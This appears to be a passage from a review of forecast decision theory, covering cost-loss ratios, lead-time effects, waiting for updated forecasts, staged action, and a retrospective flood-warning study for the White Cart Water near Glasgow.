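Georgakakos (2026), in *Incorporating Forecast and Public Response Uncertainty in Agency Timing Decisions*, extends a method he published in 2025 and studies this problem with simulations that include uncertainty in both the forecast and the public response. The initial results follow the same pattern: more specific event times allowed later evacuation statements. The time needed to evacuate and the agency's probability threshold also had an important influence on the best time to issue a statement. When the event was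 close and reasonably likely, a more risk-averse agency issued its statement sooner.

### How quickly forecasts lose value

Several 2026 studies measured how the relative economic value of AI weather models changes with lead time. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) examines forecasts of power outages caused by weather. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* includes forecasts of unusually warm or cold temperatures (each with a base rate of about 10%) and unusually strong winds at weather stations. The table gives the peak values, which apply to users whose cost-loss ratio is near the base rate.

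| Forecast | Shorter lead time | Longer lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Power outages | 0.377 at 1 day | 0.302 at 5 days |
| Temperature extremes, ensemble | 0.68–0.71 at 1 day | 0.26–0.27 at 10 days |
| Temperature extremes, single forecast | 0.47 at 1 day | 0.04–0.05 at 10 days |
| Strong winds, ensemble | 0.34 at 1 day | None from 7 days |

The outage forecasts lose only a fifth of their peak value over four days. A utility that could do much more with five days' notice than with one might therefore gain by acting on the earlier forecast. Probabilities also matter more at long lead times. At ten days, the single temperature forecast is almost worthless, while the ensemble keeps more than a third of its one-day value.

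*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) found that forecasts from the models it compared generally became less valuable as lead time increased. For rain, wind speed and air pressure patterns, the models provided little or no value to users with cost-loss ratios below 0.01.

Heavy rain loses predictability much faster. *MW-Nowcast* compared its forecasts with those of three other methods for rain above 16 and 32 mm an hour in the United States. Four and six hours ahead, the other methods had almost no value at any cost-loss ratio, while *MW-Nowcast* still had value over a wide range. For an action that needs four hours, such as moving pumps across a city, the older methods would have been of little use, even if they did well one hour ahead.

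A late start reduces the loss avoided but usually doesn't reduce the cost, so multiplying these published values by e(t) to allow for the time an action needs gives the wrong answer. In the example with four lead times, multiplying the benefit with complete protection by the effectiveness gives 2.0, 3.2, 2.25 and 0.475, while the true benefits are 1.5, 3.0, 2.0 and 0.25. The estimate is too high at every lead time, and at six hours it is nearly double the true benefit.

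As e(t) falls, the user's effective cost-loss ratio, C/(e(t)L), rises, which moves the user to a different point on the value curve. The outage forecasts are most valuable at a ratio of 0.022, so a utility with a C/L of 0.02 would get nearly the peak value if protection were complete. If a late start cut the effectiveness to 0.2, its ratio would be 0.1, where the forecasts are worth less. The saving from the forecasts is V, read at C/(e(t)L) on the curve for the same lead time, multiplied by what perfect forecasts would save with that effectiveness. For a user who would otherwise never act, perfect forecasts would save s(e(t)L − C).

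Short-range forecasts partly make up for this because they often have value over a wide range of ratios. The one-day ensemble forecasts of warm extremes are useful at ratios up to 0.71, so a user with a C/L of 0.05 would still gain something from them until the effectiveness fell to about 0.07.

### Detecting more floods or detecting them earlier

The designer of a warning system can change lead time by choosing when to start forecasting. Haimes and colleagues include Roman Krzysztofowicz's analysis of this choice for Milton, Pennsylvania, a town of about 8,000 people on the Susquehanna River. The river floods at a gauge level of 19 feet, but almost all the buildings stand above 22 feet. Krzysztofowicz used records of forecasts from 1959 to 1975 to compare systems that prepare a forecast when the river passes 11, 15 or 19 feet.

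For the zone above 22 feet, starting forecasts at 11 feet gives an average lead time of 15 hours, compared with 11 hours at 15 feet and 4 hours at 19 feet, but the later forecasts are more accurate. About 38 floods reach this zone in a century. If the town accepts five false warnings per century, the 11-foot system detects about 24 of these floods and the 15-foot system about 29.

Which system is better depends on how the action's effectiveness changes with lead time. If both systems give the same number of false warnings and the action is cheap, the 15-foot system prevents more damage when starting 11 hours ahead is at least 82% as effective as starting 15 hours ahead. The 11-foot system would be better for an action that takes 12 hours and is useless if unfinished. But the lead times are averages, so some floods would leave less than 12 hours even with that system.

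Starting late can also make some floods impossible to detect. Observers read the river level every six hours, and a fast-rising river can pass both 15 feet and flood level between readings, so the 15-foot system can detect at most 34 of the 38 floods, however many false warnings the town accepts. The 11-foot system can detect all of them, but with about 28 false warnings a century. For the lowest ground, at 19 feet, the 19-foot system has an average lead time of minus three hours, so the water usually arrives before the forecast.

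People on higher ground get more time but less reliable warnings. With the 11-foot system, the average lead time is 9 hours at 19 feet and 27 hours at 28 feet. Detecting every flood would mean issuing about 19 false warnings for 47 floods at 19 feet, and about 53 false warnings for 14 floods at 28 feet. These numbers are rough because the record contained only nine floods and Krzysztofowicz had to estimate some of the inputs by judgement.

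### When only minutes or seconds remain

Waiting for more measurements after an undersea earthquake improves the tsunami forecast but leaves less time to escape. *Real-time probabilistic tsunami forecasting via generative AI* (Oishi, Furumura and Imamura, 2026) tested a model on the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, when the wave took about 60 minutes to reach the coast at Sendai. Five minutes after the earthquake, the model's forecasts of average flood depth, based on the measurements available in 2011, ranged from about 0 to 7 metres. They took 30 to 40 minutes to converge, which would have left 20 to 30 minutes for evacuation. Japan has since installed a dense network of seafloor sensors. In simulated earthquakes with these sensors, the forecasts improved sharply after 10 minutes, leaving about 50 minutes for evacuation.

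A school that needs 40 minutes to move its pupils has to start within 20 minutes of the earthquake. With the 2011 instruments, it would have had to act while the forecast was still very uncertain. At 25 minutes, the model put the chance of at least two metres of water at 59% to 98% for three schools that were severely damaged, and at 14% for a fourth that escaped severe flooding. When lives are at stake, the threshold for evacuating is probably far below 14%, so all four schools should have evacuated.

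Earthquake early warning leaves even less time. Instruments near where an earthquake starts detect the first waves and send an alert that travels faster than the strong shaking, which typically spreads at about 3.5 km per second. A site 70 km away has about 20 seconds, minus the time it takes to detect the earthquake and deliver the alert. But a large earthquake grows as the break spreads along the fault, which can take a minute or more, so the first few seconds may not show how strong the shaking will become.

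Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, calculated how much warning is physically possible if no one can predict an earthquake's final size. They assumed no delays in processing or delivery. Strong shaking at a distant site can be forecast only after the earthquake has grown large, and by then the waves may be close. People who choose alerts for weak expected shaking therefore get more time on average than people who choose alerts only for strong shaking, whose alerts may come too late to use.

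Suppose that, soon after an earthquake starts, a site has a 10% chance of strong shaking, which would cause a loss of 100. Acting immediately avoids 90% of the loss, while waiting until strong shaking is certain leaves time to avoid only 20%. If the action costs 1, as taking cover might, acting immediately saves an average of 8 per earthquake and waiting saves 1.9. If it costs 10, as stopping a production line might, then on average acting immediately loses 1 and waiting saves 1. Acting a few seconds earlier can therefore be worth many false alarms when the action costs little, but may not be when it costs more.

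Even complete information about the earthquake would not eliminate false alarms. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (2019), Minson and colleagues examined how much shaking varies between sites when the earthquake's size and location are known. It varies so much that correct alerts for damaging shaking would not be the most common outcome. They found that users who tolerate false alarms do best if alerts are sent even when the expected shaking is well below the level that causes damage.

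*On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* cites an earthquake system that triggers an alarm when the probability of intense shaking exceeds a threshold, and notes that agencies often choose such thresholds empirically, for example from past local damage. A single threshold can't suit every site in the same earthquake. Strong shaking reaches a site 20 km from where the earthquake starts in about six seconds, and detecting the earthquake and delivering the warning may take all of that time.

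## Acting now or waiting for the next forecast

Someone who doesn't act on today's forecast can often decide again using tomorrow's. The rule p > C/(eL) leaves out this option because it compares acting now with never acting. Waiting may be better if the forecast improves enough to make up for the weaker protection that comes from acting later.

### Solving the last decision first

Suppose again that an action costs 5 and the event would cause a loss of 100 without it. The action avoids 80% of the loss if it starts 48 hours ahead, but 50% if it starts 24 hours ahead. The forecast at 48 hours gives the event a probability p, and by 24 hours that probability will have either risen to 50% or fallen to zero. If the forecasts are calibrated, the chance of a rise must be 2p, because the event happens in only half of the cases that reach 50%.

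Backward induction solves such problems by working out the last decision first, then the earlier ones. At 24 hours, a user who faces a 50% chance should act, because the expected cost is 30 with action (the cost of 5, plus half of the residual loss of 50) and 50 without it. If the forecast has fallen to zero, the user should do nothing. At 48 hours, there is a 2p chance that the next forecast will be 50%, so waiting has an expected cost of 2p × 30, or 60p. Acting immediately has an expected cost of 5 + 20p, which is lower only when p is above 12.5%.

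| Forecast at 48 hours | Never act | Act now | Wait for the 24-hour forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 6 | **3** |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | **6** |
| 12.5% | 12.5 | **7.5** | **7.5** |
| 20% | 20 | **9** | 12 |

For a single decision at 48 hours, the threshold was 6.25%. The option to wait for the next forecast doubles it to 12.5%. At a forecast of 10%, waiting saves the cost of 5 in the 80% of cases where the next forecast falls to zero, an average saving of 4. It also allows an extra 30 of damage whenever the event happens, an average loss of 3, so waiting is better. At 20%, the average saving is 3 and the average loss is 6, so the user should act at once.

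The value of waiting is the expected saving from keeping the decision open until a later forecast. Compared with never acting, waiting saves 100p − 60p, or 40p, and acting now saves 80p − 5. Acting now is the better choice only if 80p − 5 is more than 40p, not just more than zero.

Suppose the action would avoid only 10 of the loss if it started 24 hours ahead. With a 50% chance of the event, it would then save 5 on average and cost 5, so the user would gain nothing from being able to act later. Waiting would cost 100p, the same as never acting, and the early threshold would return to 6.25%. The same is true if the action is impossible at 24 hours. The value of waiting raises the threshold for acting early, but that value disappears as the deadline for effective action approaches. A user who sees an 8% forecast at 48 hours is right to wait for the next forecast if acting later would still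 avoid half of the loss, but wrong to wait if it would avoid only a tenth.

The right choice also depends on how informative the next forecast will be. Suppose that, instead of becoming 50% or zero, a 10% forecast will become 20% or zero with equal chances. At 20%, acting 24 hours ahead costs an average of 15, so waiting costs half that, 7.5, on average. Acting at once costs 7, so the user should no longer wait. The current probability, the costs and the effectiveness of protection are the same as before, but the choice changes because the next forecast is less informative.

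Backward induction works the same way with more than two forecasts. In the earlier example with four lead times, the non-zero forecasts were 10% at 96 hours, 25% at 48, 50% at 24 and 100% at 6. The table starts with the last decision, and each figure for waiting is calculated from the best choice in the row above.

| Lead time | Forecast when not zero | Average expense of acting | Average expense of waiting |
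|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 100% | **95** | 100 (no later chance to act) |
| 24 hours | 50% | **30** | 47.5 |
| 48 hours | 25% | **10** | 15 |
| 96 hours | 10% | 7 | **4** |

The best plan is to wait at 96 hours and act at 48 if the forecast is still above zero. A user who had to choose one lead time in advance would also choose 48 hours, so the option to wait adds nothing here. The option helps when forecasts at the same lead time can give different probabilities. If the 48-hour forecast in the first example is equally likely to be 10% or 20%, always acting at 48 hours costs 8 on average and always waiting costs 9. Acting at 20% and waiting at 10% lowers the average cost to 7.5.

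### The extended cost-loss model

In *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020) turn this reasoning into a general rule for two forecasts. Their example is an outdoor event on Saturday. The organiser can cancel on Thursday at a cost of C₂ or on Friday at a higher cost of C₁. Bad weather on the day would force a last-minute cancellation, with a still larger loss, L.

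On Friday, the organiser faces the basic problem and should cancel if the probability of bad weather is above C₁/L. On Thursday, the organiser needs two other probabilities. One is p′, the chance that Friday's forecast will be high enough to make the organiser cancel. The other is q (written as p-hat in the paper), the chance of bad weather if the organiser doesn't cancel on Friday. Waiting costs C₁ with probability p′, and otherwise an average of qL. The organiser should therefore cancel on Thursday if

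C₂ < p′C₁ + (1 − p′)qL, or equivalently p′ > (C₂ − qL)/(C₁ − qL).

The preprint's equation 1 omits a minus sign in the first of these conditions but gives the second correctly. If cancelling costs the same on both days, the right-hand side of the second condition is 1 and the organiser should never cancel early. If C₂ is less than qL, the right-hand side is negative and the organiser should always cancel early, because even when Friday's forecast looks good enough to go ahead, the expected loss is larger than the Thursday fee.

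In this model, cancelling avoids the whole loss, and waiting only makes cancelling more expensive. The rule also works for partial protection if C₂ and C₁ include the average loss that remains after acting. In the example with two forecasts, C₂ becomes 5 + 20p, C₁ becomes 30, p′ is 2p and q is zero, which gives the same threshold of 12.5%.

### Why no one can predict the average change

To find p′ and q, the organiser has to know on Thursday how likely each possible Friday forecast is. Calibration helps, because the possible later probabilities must average to the current one. If forecasters expected a 20% forecast to become 30% on average by tomorrow, they should already be forecasting 30%. Jewson and colleagues compare this with the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that no one can predict changes in share prices because traders would already have acted on any predictable change.

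A user can still know that a forecast will probably fall. In the first example, a 10% forecast falls to zero four times out of five and rises to 50% one time in five, so the average change is zero. A calibrated forecast that has risen three times in a row gives no reason to expect another rise on average.

The typical size of the changes is predictable. Suppose the errors of a temperature forecast follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of s₂ on Thursday and a smaller one, s₁, on Friday. The change between the two forecasts must be independent of Friday's error, because otherwise forecasters could use the change to improve Friday's forecast. The variances therefore add up:

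s₂² = s₁² + variance of the change.

Past errors at the two lead times are then enough to calculate both probabilities. The organiser can draw many possible Friday forecasts from a normal distribution centred on Thursday's forecast and calculate the chance of bad weather for each. The share of these forecasts that would lead to cancellation is p′, and the average chance of bad weather among the rest is q.

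In the Stockholm forecasts that Jewson and colleagues used, the standard deviations were 4.21 degrees for the earlier forecast and 3.79 for the later one, so the typical change between forecasts was about 1.8 degrees. Suppose the organiser must cancel if the temperature passes a limit two degrees above Thursday's forecast. The chance of passing it is about 32%. If L is 100 and cancelling on Friday costs 30, p′ is about 50% and q about 19%, so waiting costs 24.5 on average. If cancelling on Thursday costs 27, the 32% chance is high enough to justify cancelling then under the basic rule, but waiting would save the organiser 2.5 on average.

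### Tests on temperature forecasts

Jewson and colleagues compared their rule with three simpler ones. The first always waits for the later forecast, the second always decides using the earlier one, and the third applies the basic rule to each forecast in turn. They counted a temperature in the highest 30% as bad weather. Cancelling late cost between 10% and 60% of the loss, and up to 1.6 times as much as cancelling early.

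The first test used 10,000 artificial pairs of forecasts, with outcomes, that met all the assumptions. No simpler rule beat the extended one at any setting. Always waiting did as well when cancelling early was no cheaper than cancelling later. When cancelling early was much cheaper, deciding from the earlier forecast did about as well, and so did applying the basic rule twice. The extended rule helped most when cancelling early and waiting were both reasonable choices.

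The test on real data used ECMWF forecasts for Stockholm made 108 and 36 hours ahead. Jewson and colleagues used the summers of 1979 to 1988 to correct the forecasts and tested the rules on 2,760 days from the next 30 summers. As part of the correction, they checked each forecast against the previous one, because raw forecasts may change in predictable ways. The extended rule did best at most settings, but applying the basic rule twice did better at some settings where late cancellation cost 50% or 60% of the loss. Where late cancellation cost 30% or 40%, the extended rule had a larger lead than in the artificial data.

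Jewson and colleagues attribute these differences mostly to chance, because the real sample was smaller, but errors that don't quite fit the assumptions may also have contributed. The test supports the rule for temperature at one place, with forecasts that they chose three days apart to make any benefit easier to see. Daily rain doesn't follow a normal distribution, so it would need a different method for finding p′ and q.

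Someone who sees only today's probability can't make these calculations. Messori, Jewson and Scher (2025), in *Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts*, suggest telling the public simple facts about how forecasts change, such as that a one-day forecast of heavy rain is better than a five-day forecast nine times out of ten. That might help someone decide whether to postpone a drive, but calculating the value of waiting also requires knowing how far the probability is likely to move. Tankov and Tinsi (2021), in *Decision making with dynamic probabilistic forecasts*, estimate this from ensemble forecasts. They model how the range of predicted outcomes changes with each update and use the result to plan wind power trading.

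### Waiting as a hurricane approaches

In the 1950s, the mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a set of methods for making decisions in several stages. Jewson and colleagues write that climate scientists seem largely unaware of these methods, but Regnier and Harr (2006) had already applied them to hurricanes in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*. They considered someone with property at Norfolk, Virginia, or Galveston, Texas, who can prepare now or wait for the next forecast update. At Norfolk, for example, a fleet commander may have to decide whether to order ships out of port.

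*The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability* (Lederer, 2008) describes the model, which divides the Atlantic into cells of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. A storm moves between cells in six-hour steps. The chance of each move is the share of past storms in the same cell that made it, based on 538 storms from 1950 to 2002. In a region near the Caribbean, where turns strongly affect the landfall location, the chance also depends on the storm's direction. A storm counts as striking the target if its centre enters the target's cell or one of six neighbouring cells.

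In the model, preparing costs 10% of the avoidable loss if it starts by a critical lead time. After that, the cost rises linearly or exponentially, reaching the whole avoidable loss when the storm arrives. The remaining time is the time until the earliest moment the storm could strike.

Backward induction gives each storm position an expected expense:

expense at a position = the smaller of (the cost of preparing now) and (the average expense at the storm's next position).

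A user who has not prepared when the storm strikes bears the whole avoidable loss. Regnier and Harr compared a user who prepares only when preparing now costs no more than waiting for the next forecast with one who applies the basic rule at every update. The second user prepares as soon as the cost is no more than the strike probability times the avoidable loss.

In an earlier conference paper, *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, Regnier and Harr give the basic rule, which is to prepare if C < pL. For a user who expects further forecasts, they subtract the value of waiting from pL before comparing it with C.

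Anticipating updates reduced the expected expense by up to 6% at Norfolk and up to 8% at Galveston, depending on the critical lead time and how the cost rose. At some settings it saved nothing. The savings were largest for critical lead times of 24 to 60 hours, when a delay of 6 to 12 hours often brought useful information. Much shorter critical lead times probably leave little to learn before the storm arrives, and at much longer ones the storm may still be too far away for either user to prepare yet.

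Regnier and Harr also simulated 10,000 storms. Anticipating forecast updates cut false alarms by about 25%, but led to slightly more late preparations and strikes on unprepared targets. An official who thinks an unprepared strike is worse than Regnier and Harr assumed should therefore wait less.

These savings are modest because the comparison is with someone who already rechecks the basic rule every six hours. They are also uncertain because the simulated storms follow the same model of storm motion as the decision rule, so the simulation doesn't test how the rule would perform if that model were wrong. The model is less accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts. Better forecasts could make waiting more valuable if the next update settles more of the uncertainty, or less valuable if today's forecast has already settled it.

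The value of waiting can also differ between two storms with the same strike probability. One may be about to make a turn that will show where it is going, while the other's path may stay uncertain until the storm is close. In a 2006 talk, *Information forecasting for hurricane preparation*, Regnier and Harr suggest a separate "information forecast" of how knowledge about a storm will improve, so that officials can estimate what they would gain by waiting.

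Preparing faster is another way to save money, because it lets people act on later forecasts. Kim and Bickel (2007) model this for hurricane evacuations, and *What Is Six Hours Worth?* measures the benefit using real hurricane forecasts. Regnier and Harr's user, however, does better than one who applies the basic rule by making better use of existing forecasts, which may cost less than shortening the preparation.

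### Which lead times deserve better forecasts

A hurricane preparation is hard to undo, but many forecast users can revise their decisions repeatedly. A company can adjust its production every month, and a relief organisation can keep moving its supplies as a storm's path becomes clearer. In *Prediction*, Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen (2018) studied which improvements in forecasting help such users most. In their model, the user chooses an activity level in each period and pays a penalty equal to half the square of the difference between that level and the best level for the period. Changing the level costs α/2 times the square of the change, so a larger α makes changes more expensive.

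Because the cost rises with the square of the change, one large change costs more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. If α is 1, moving 10 units at once costs 50, while moving 2 units in each of five periods costs 10 in total. An early forecast is useful because it gives the user time to move gradually. In each period, the best choice is a weighted average of the current level and the expected best levels in all future periods, with less weight on periods further ahead.

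The user receives new forecasts for every future period at each step. Millner and Heyen measure their accuracy by precision, the inverse of the variance of the errors. They first calculate what a very small gain in precision is worth at each lead time, ignoring the way forecasts at different lead times can replace one another. Compared with a gain in forecasts one step ahead, the value of the same gain m steps ahead is

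(β/φ)^(m−1) × [1 − (a²β)^m] / [1 − a²β].

The discount factor β reduces the value of later savings, and φ is lower when uncertainty grows faster with distance into the future. The user's best choice puts weight a on the current level, where a lies between 0 and 1 and rises with α. Discounting favours short-range forecasts, while growing uncertainty favours long-range ones because there is more to learn about the distant future. The last part of the formula gives the benefit of early warning. It never exceeds about 1.5, even when β is 0.95 and α is 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly large.

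The formula overstates the value of long-range accuracy when uncertainty grows quickly. It ignores that a forecast made ten steps ahead will be followed by nine more for the same day, which can correct its errors before the user has made most of the changes. When Millner and Heyen include this, accuracy at one lead time partly replaces accuracy at another. They then ask how a user would divide a fixed total of precision between lead times. In their main examples, most of it goes to forecasts one to four steps ahead. Lead times beyond ten steps get very little, even when changes are very expensive.

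Millner and Heyen (2017), in *Valuing predictability*, applied an earlier version of the model to forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks. Between 1970 and 2015, track errors fell most at long lead times. But for users with an α of 1 or less, much of the gain in value came from the smaller improvements at short lead times. Improvements beyond 48 hours added much value only when α was above about 4, and even then improvements beyond 96 hours contributed less than 15% of the gain.

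That result is of little use for evacuations. The model assumes that the best choices in different periods are independent, so news about one period doesn't help to predict the best choice in the next. Millner and Heyen need this assumption to separate the effects of different lead times, but a hurricane's position on Tuesday helps to predict its position on Wednesday. The model also assumes that a wrong choice is equally bad in either direction and in every situation, but sending too many buses to a town is usually much less serious than sending too few.

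More importantly, the model has no deadline. A late change becomes more expensive but never impossible, so people can always use an accurate short-range forecast to correct an earlier mistake. But the flood gate takes four hours to shut, so a forecast that arrives less than four hours before the flood is too late to shut it fully. Millner and Heyen recognise this exception for decisions that people make only once, a fixed time before the outcome. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who can't change their crops a couple of months after planting if the weather turns bad. They need accurate forecasts at planting time, and better forecasts in midsummer can't replace them.

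Many real responses combine both kinds of decision. A relief organisation can redirect its trucks every day, but only if it hired drivers the week before. Accurate long-range forecasts help it decide whether to hire the drivers, and accurate short-range forecasts help it choose the route.

### Cheap first steps that keep a later action possible

Hiring the drivers is an example of staged action, in which an inexpensive early step makes a later, more expensive one possible or more effective. In the example with two forecasts, suppose the user can pay 1 at 48 hours to move equipment into place. The full action at 24 hours would still cost 5, but it would avoid a loss of 80 instead of 50.

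If the forecast rises to 50%, acting has an expected cost of 15, which is 5 plus half of the residual loss of 20. The staged plan therefore has an expected cost of 1 + 2p × 15, or 1 + 30p.

| Forecast at 48 hours | Wait without preparing | Prepare, then act if the forecast rises | Take the full action now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | **1.2** | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 6 | **4** | 7 |
| 20% | 12 | **7** | 9 |
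| 45% | 27 | 14.5 | **14** |

Preparing is the best choice when the forecast probability is between 3.3% and 40%. Without the option to prepare, the user would take the full action at any probability above 12.5%. With the staged plan, the user therefore starts acting at a much lower probability but postpones the expensive part until the evidence is stronger.

On its own, the first step avoids no loss, so its threshold under the simple rule would be infinite. It is worth paying for only because it preserves the choice to act later. At a forecast of 12.5%, where acting now and waiting would otherwise cost the same, the user could pay up to 3.75 for it. The step is worth less at lower probabilities, because the user is less likely to need the later action, and at higher ones, because there is less reason to postpone the full action.

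Staging is even more useful when there is a hard deadline. If the action were impossible at 24 hours without preparation, the expected loss from waiting would be 100p, and the first step would be worthwhile at forecasts above about 1.4%. The first step makes the later action possible, so waiting for the next forecast is useful again.

The benefit of the staged plan depends on how much effectiveness the first step preserves. If that step raised the effectiveness at 24 hours from 0.5 to only 0.6, the plan would cost 1 + 50p and would be best only for probabilities between 10% and 13.3%. The next forecast must also provide useful information. If the probability were certain not to change, a user who meant to act would do better to take the full action at once and save the cost of the first step.

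First steps will often turn out to be unnecessary. At a forecast of 10%, the user in the example prepares and then takes no further action four times out of five. Each of these cases wastes only 1, compared with 5 for a false alarm with the full action. But the first step may really cost more than 1 for an organisation that needs the same staff or equipment elsewhere.

Sometimes the first step comes long before any forecast of the event exists. *D Minus Months* (Regnier and Feldmeier, 2022) describes how the Allies prepared for the invasion of Normandy in 1944. In the months before, planners set up the forecasting process and committed national resources so that the forces could wait until the last possible hour for the decision to invade. General Eisenhower and his staff could then use the final weather forecasts, which would have come too late if the forces had needed an earlier decision.

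## Flood warnings tested on past forecasts

A retrospective calculation estimates how much people would have saved by acting on past forecasts. Researchers apply one decision rule, such as "act if the chance of flooding is at least 20%", to a series of past forecasts. They compare each decision with what the river then did, and add up the cost of every response and the loss from every flood. Agencies replace their forecasting models every few years, so researchers often remake the old forecasts by running a single model on past data.

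Researchers can compare past forecasts with river records to count how many floods the forecasts would have predicted. Because nobody acted on those forecasts, researchers have to assume what a response would have cost and how much damage it would have prevented. The best lead time can depend on these assumptions.

### Household warnings near Glasgow

Verkade and Werner applied this method to the White Cart Water, a small river that runs through the south of Glasgow. It drains 106 square kilometres above the gauge at Overlee, and rain takes about three hours to reach the gauge. The Scottish Environment Protection Agency must by law issue flood warnings at least three hours ahead.

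They first calculated the expected annual damage without warnings, which is the long-run average flood damage per year. They estimated how often the river reaches each level, how many homes it floods at that level and how much damage the water does inside them. They then weighted the damage at each level by that level's yearly probability and added the results, which gave £394,695 a year.

They then split this damage into avoidable and unavoidable parts. They count damage to the building as unavoidable because a few hours is too little time to protect it. Residents can save some of the contents, and with more time they can save more kinds of items. The second column of the table gives the damage residents would avoid each year if every forecast were perfect, before subtracting the cost of responding. The other columns show how real single-value forecasts performed. These forecasts predict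 one river level, and a warning is issued if that level is above the flood threshold.

| Lead time | Damage avoided with perfect forecasts | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | £7,824 (2%) | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 hours | £10,055 (3%) | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 hours | £10,566 (3%) | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 hours | £35,221 (9%) | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 hours | £44,782 (11%) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 hours | £44,782 (11%) | 6 | 9 | 3 |

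Even perfect forecasts would prevent only about a tenth of the damage. More than half of that reduction comes from extending the warning time from the legal minimum of three hours to four, which more than triples the damage avoided.

Real forecasts save less, because residents get no warning of some floods and pay for some unnecessary responses. If A is the damage avoided with perfect forecasts, r is the cost-loss ratio, and h, m and f are the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms, the yearly saving is

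A × [h − (h + f)r] / (h + m).

With a ratio of 0.2, for example, five-hour warnings save £44,782 × (8 − 2)/14, or about £19,200 a year.

Verkade and Werner found that five-hour warnings saved the most for cost-loss ratios up to about 0.8, and one-hour warnings above that, though the counts in the table put the change at 0.75. Two in ten of the five-hour warnings were false alarms, so acting on them loses money at ratios above 0.8. None of the one-hour warnings were false alarms, so acting on them pays at any ratio below 1. A sixth hour of warning doesn't help, because residents can't save anything more and the forecasts are worse.

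### What probability forecasts added

Verkade and Werner turned the single-value forecasts into probabilities by measuring how far the forecasts had missed the true river level over five years. They then tested the probabilities on almost eleven later years. One morning in February 1998, the system gave a 20% chance that the river would pass its flood level six hours later, and it did. A resident with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 should have acted on that forecast.

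The table compares four rules for issuing warnings three hours ahead. The last two columns give the yearly savings for two cost-loss ratios.

| Rule for warning | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Saving, ratio 0.2 | Saving, ratio 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-value forecast above flood level | 6 | 9 | 2 | £3,100 | £300 |
| Probability at least 10% | 15 | 0 | 17 | £6,100 | −£5,200 |
| Probability at least 20% | 13 | 2 | 7 | **£6,300** | −£700 |
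| Probability at least 60% | 8 | 7 | 2 | £4,200 | **£700** |

For users with a ratio of 0.2, a 20% threshold doubles the saving. The single-value forecasts gave the same counts as a 70% threshold, which is far too high for people with cheap protection. But people with expensive protection would lose money if the agency warned at 10% or 20%. An official review of Britain's 2007 floods had suggested considering a lower probability threshold for warnings, but Verkade and Werner caution that this may not be good for all users.

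They found that the best probability threshold did better than the single-value forecast at every lead time. The comparison favours the probabilities, because it uses the threshold that turned out best for each user, and they didn't check whether the probabilities were calibrated. They also point out that an agency might get the same benefit from single-value forecasts by warning at a predicted level somewhat below the flood level. This is plausible because the probabilities came from the same single-value forecasts. Most of the gain seems to come from letting users with cheap protection act sooner, and a lower warning level would do that too.

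### How far the Glasgow result holds

The test had 15,872 forecasts at each lead time, but the river was above flood level for only 12 to 15 of them. Four forecasts a day can also miss a short flood and count a long one twice. Verkade and Werner attribute the better performance of the five-hour forecasts over the three-hour ones to this sparse sampling. The advantage of five hours over six is just as uncertain, since residents avoid the same damage at both lead times and the forecasts differ by only two hits and one false alarm. The advantage of four or more hours over three depends less on chance in a few floods, because it comes mainly from the assumptions about which household items people can move in the time available.

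The forecasts also had an advantage over real ones because the model used the rain that actually fell instead of forecast rain. Verkade and Werner argue that this helps single-value and probability forecasts equally. But it probably helps more at longer lead times, which would therefore lose more of their value with forecast rain. Rain takes about three hours to reach Overlee, so a forecast one or two hours ahead depends mostly on rain that has already fallen, while one five hours ahead depends partly on rain still to come.

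Rain forecasts can still be useful much earlier. *The Value of Precipitation Forecasts to Anticipate Floods* (Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2025) turned ECMWF forecasts of extreme rain into triggers for early action and found high potential economic value two to three days ahead across large parts of Europe. This supports preparing early for extreme rain over a region, but it doesn't show that anyone could predict days ahead whether a river as small as the White Cart will flood particular streets.

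The assumption about cost matters even more. Verkade and Werner keep the cost-loss ratio the same at every lead time, so the cost of responding falls in proportion to the loss that people can still avoid. A one-hour response then costs less than a fifth as much as a five-hour response. This may be realistic for a family that has time to carry only a few things upstairs, but not for a crew that charges a fixed call-out fee.

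The next table shows the results for the single-value forecasts if the response costs the same whenever it starts. This cost is set at 20% of what a five-hour response saves in an average flood.

| Lead time | Yearly saving with a constant ratio of 0.2 | Action threshold with a fixed cost | Yearly saving with a fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | £5,200 | Never pays | −£900 |
| 2 hours | £5,500 | 89% | −£500 |
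| 3 hours | £3,100 | 85% | −£600 |
| 4 hours | £13,100 | 25% | £11,900 |
| 5 hours | £19,200 | 20% | **£19,200** |
| 6 hours | £12,500 | 20% | £12,500 |

Warnings up to three hours ahead now lose money. At one hour, the response costs more than it saves even if the flood is certain. Probability forecasts don't help at three hours either. With the best threshold for issuing warnings, eight in ten warnings were correct, but acting is worthwhile only if the chance of a flood is at least 85%.

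If the cost is fixed, there is also no reason to prefer one-hour warnings when protection is expensive. Five hours is then the best lead time at any cost up to 80% of what a five-hour response saves. Above that, responding isn't worth the cost at any lead time. The true cost for most households probably lies between the two assumptions. Verkade and Werner acknowledge that a user's cost-loss ratio may depend on the lead time.

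Their estimates for short warnings changed during the work. *Estimating the benefits of probabilistic flood warning systems*, a conference abstract from the same year, reported that single-value forecasts on the White Cart brought a benefit only with three or more hours of lead time. The full paper finds a benefit at one hour as well. Both estimates cover only property and leave out deaths and injuries, although an hour is long enough for most people to get away from the water.

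### Sandbags and volunteers beside the Nile

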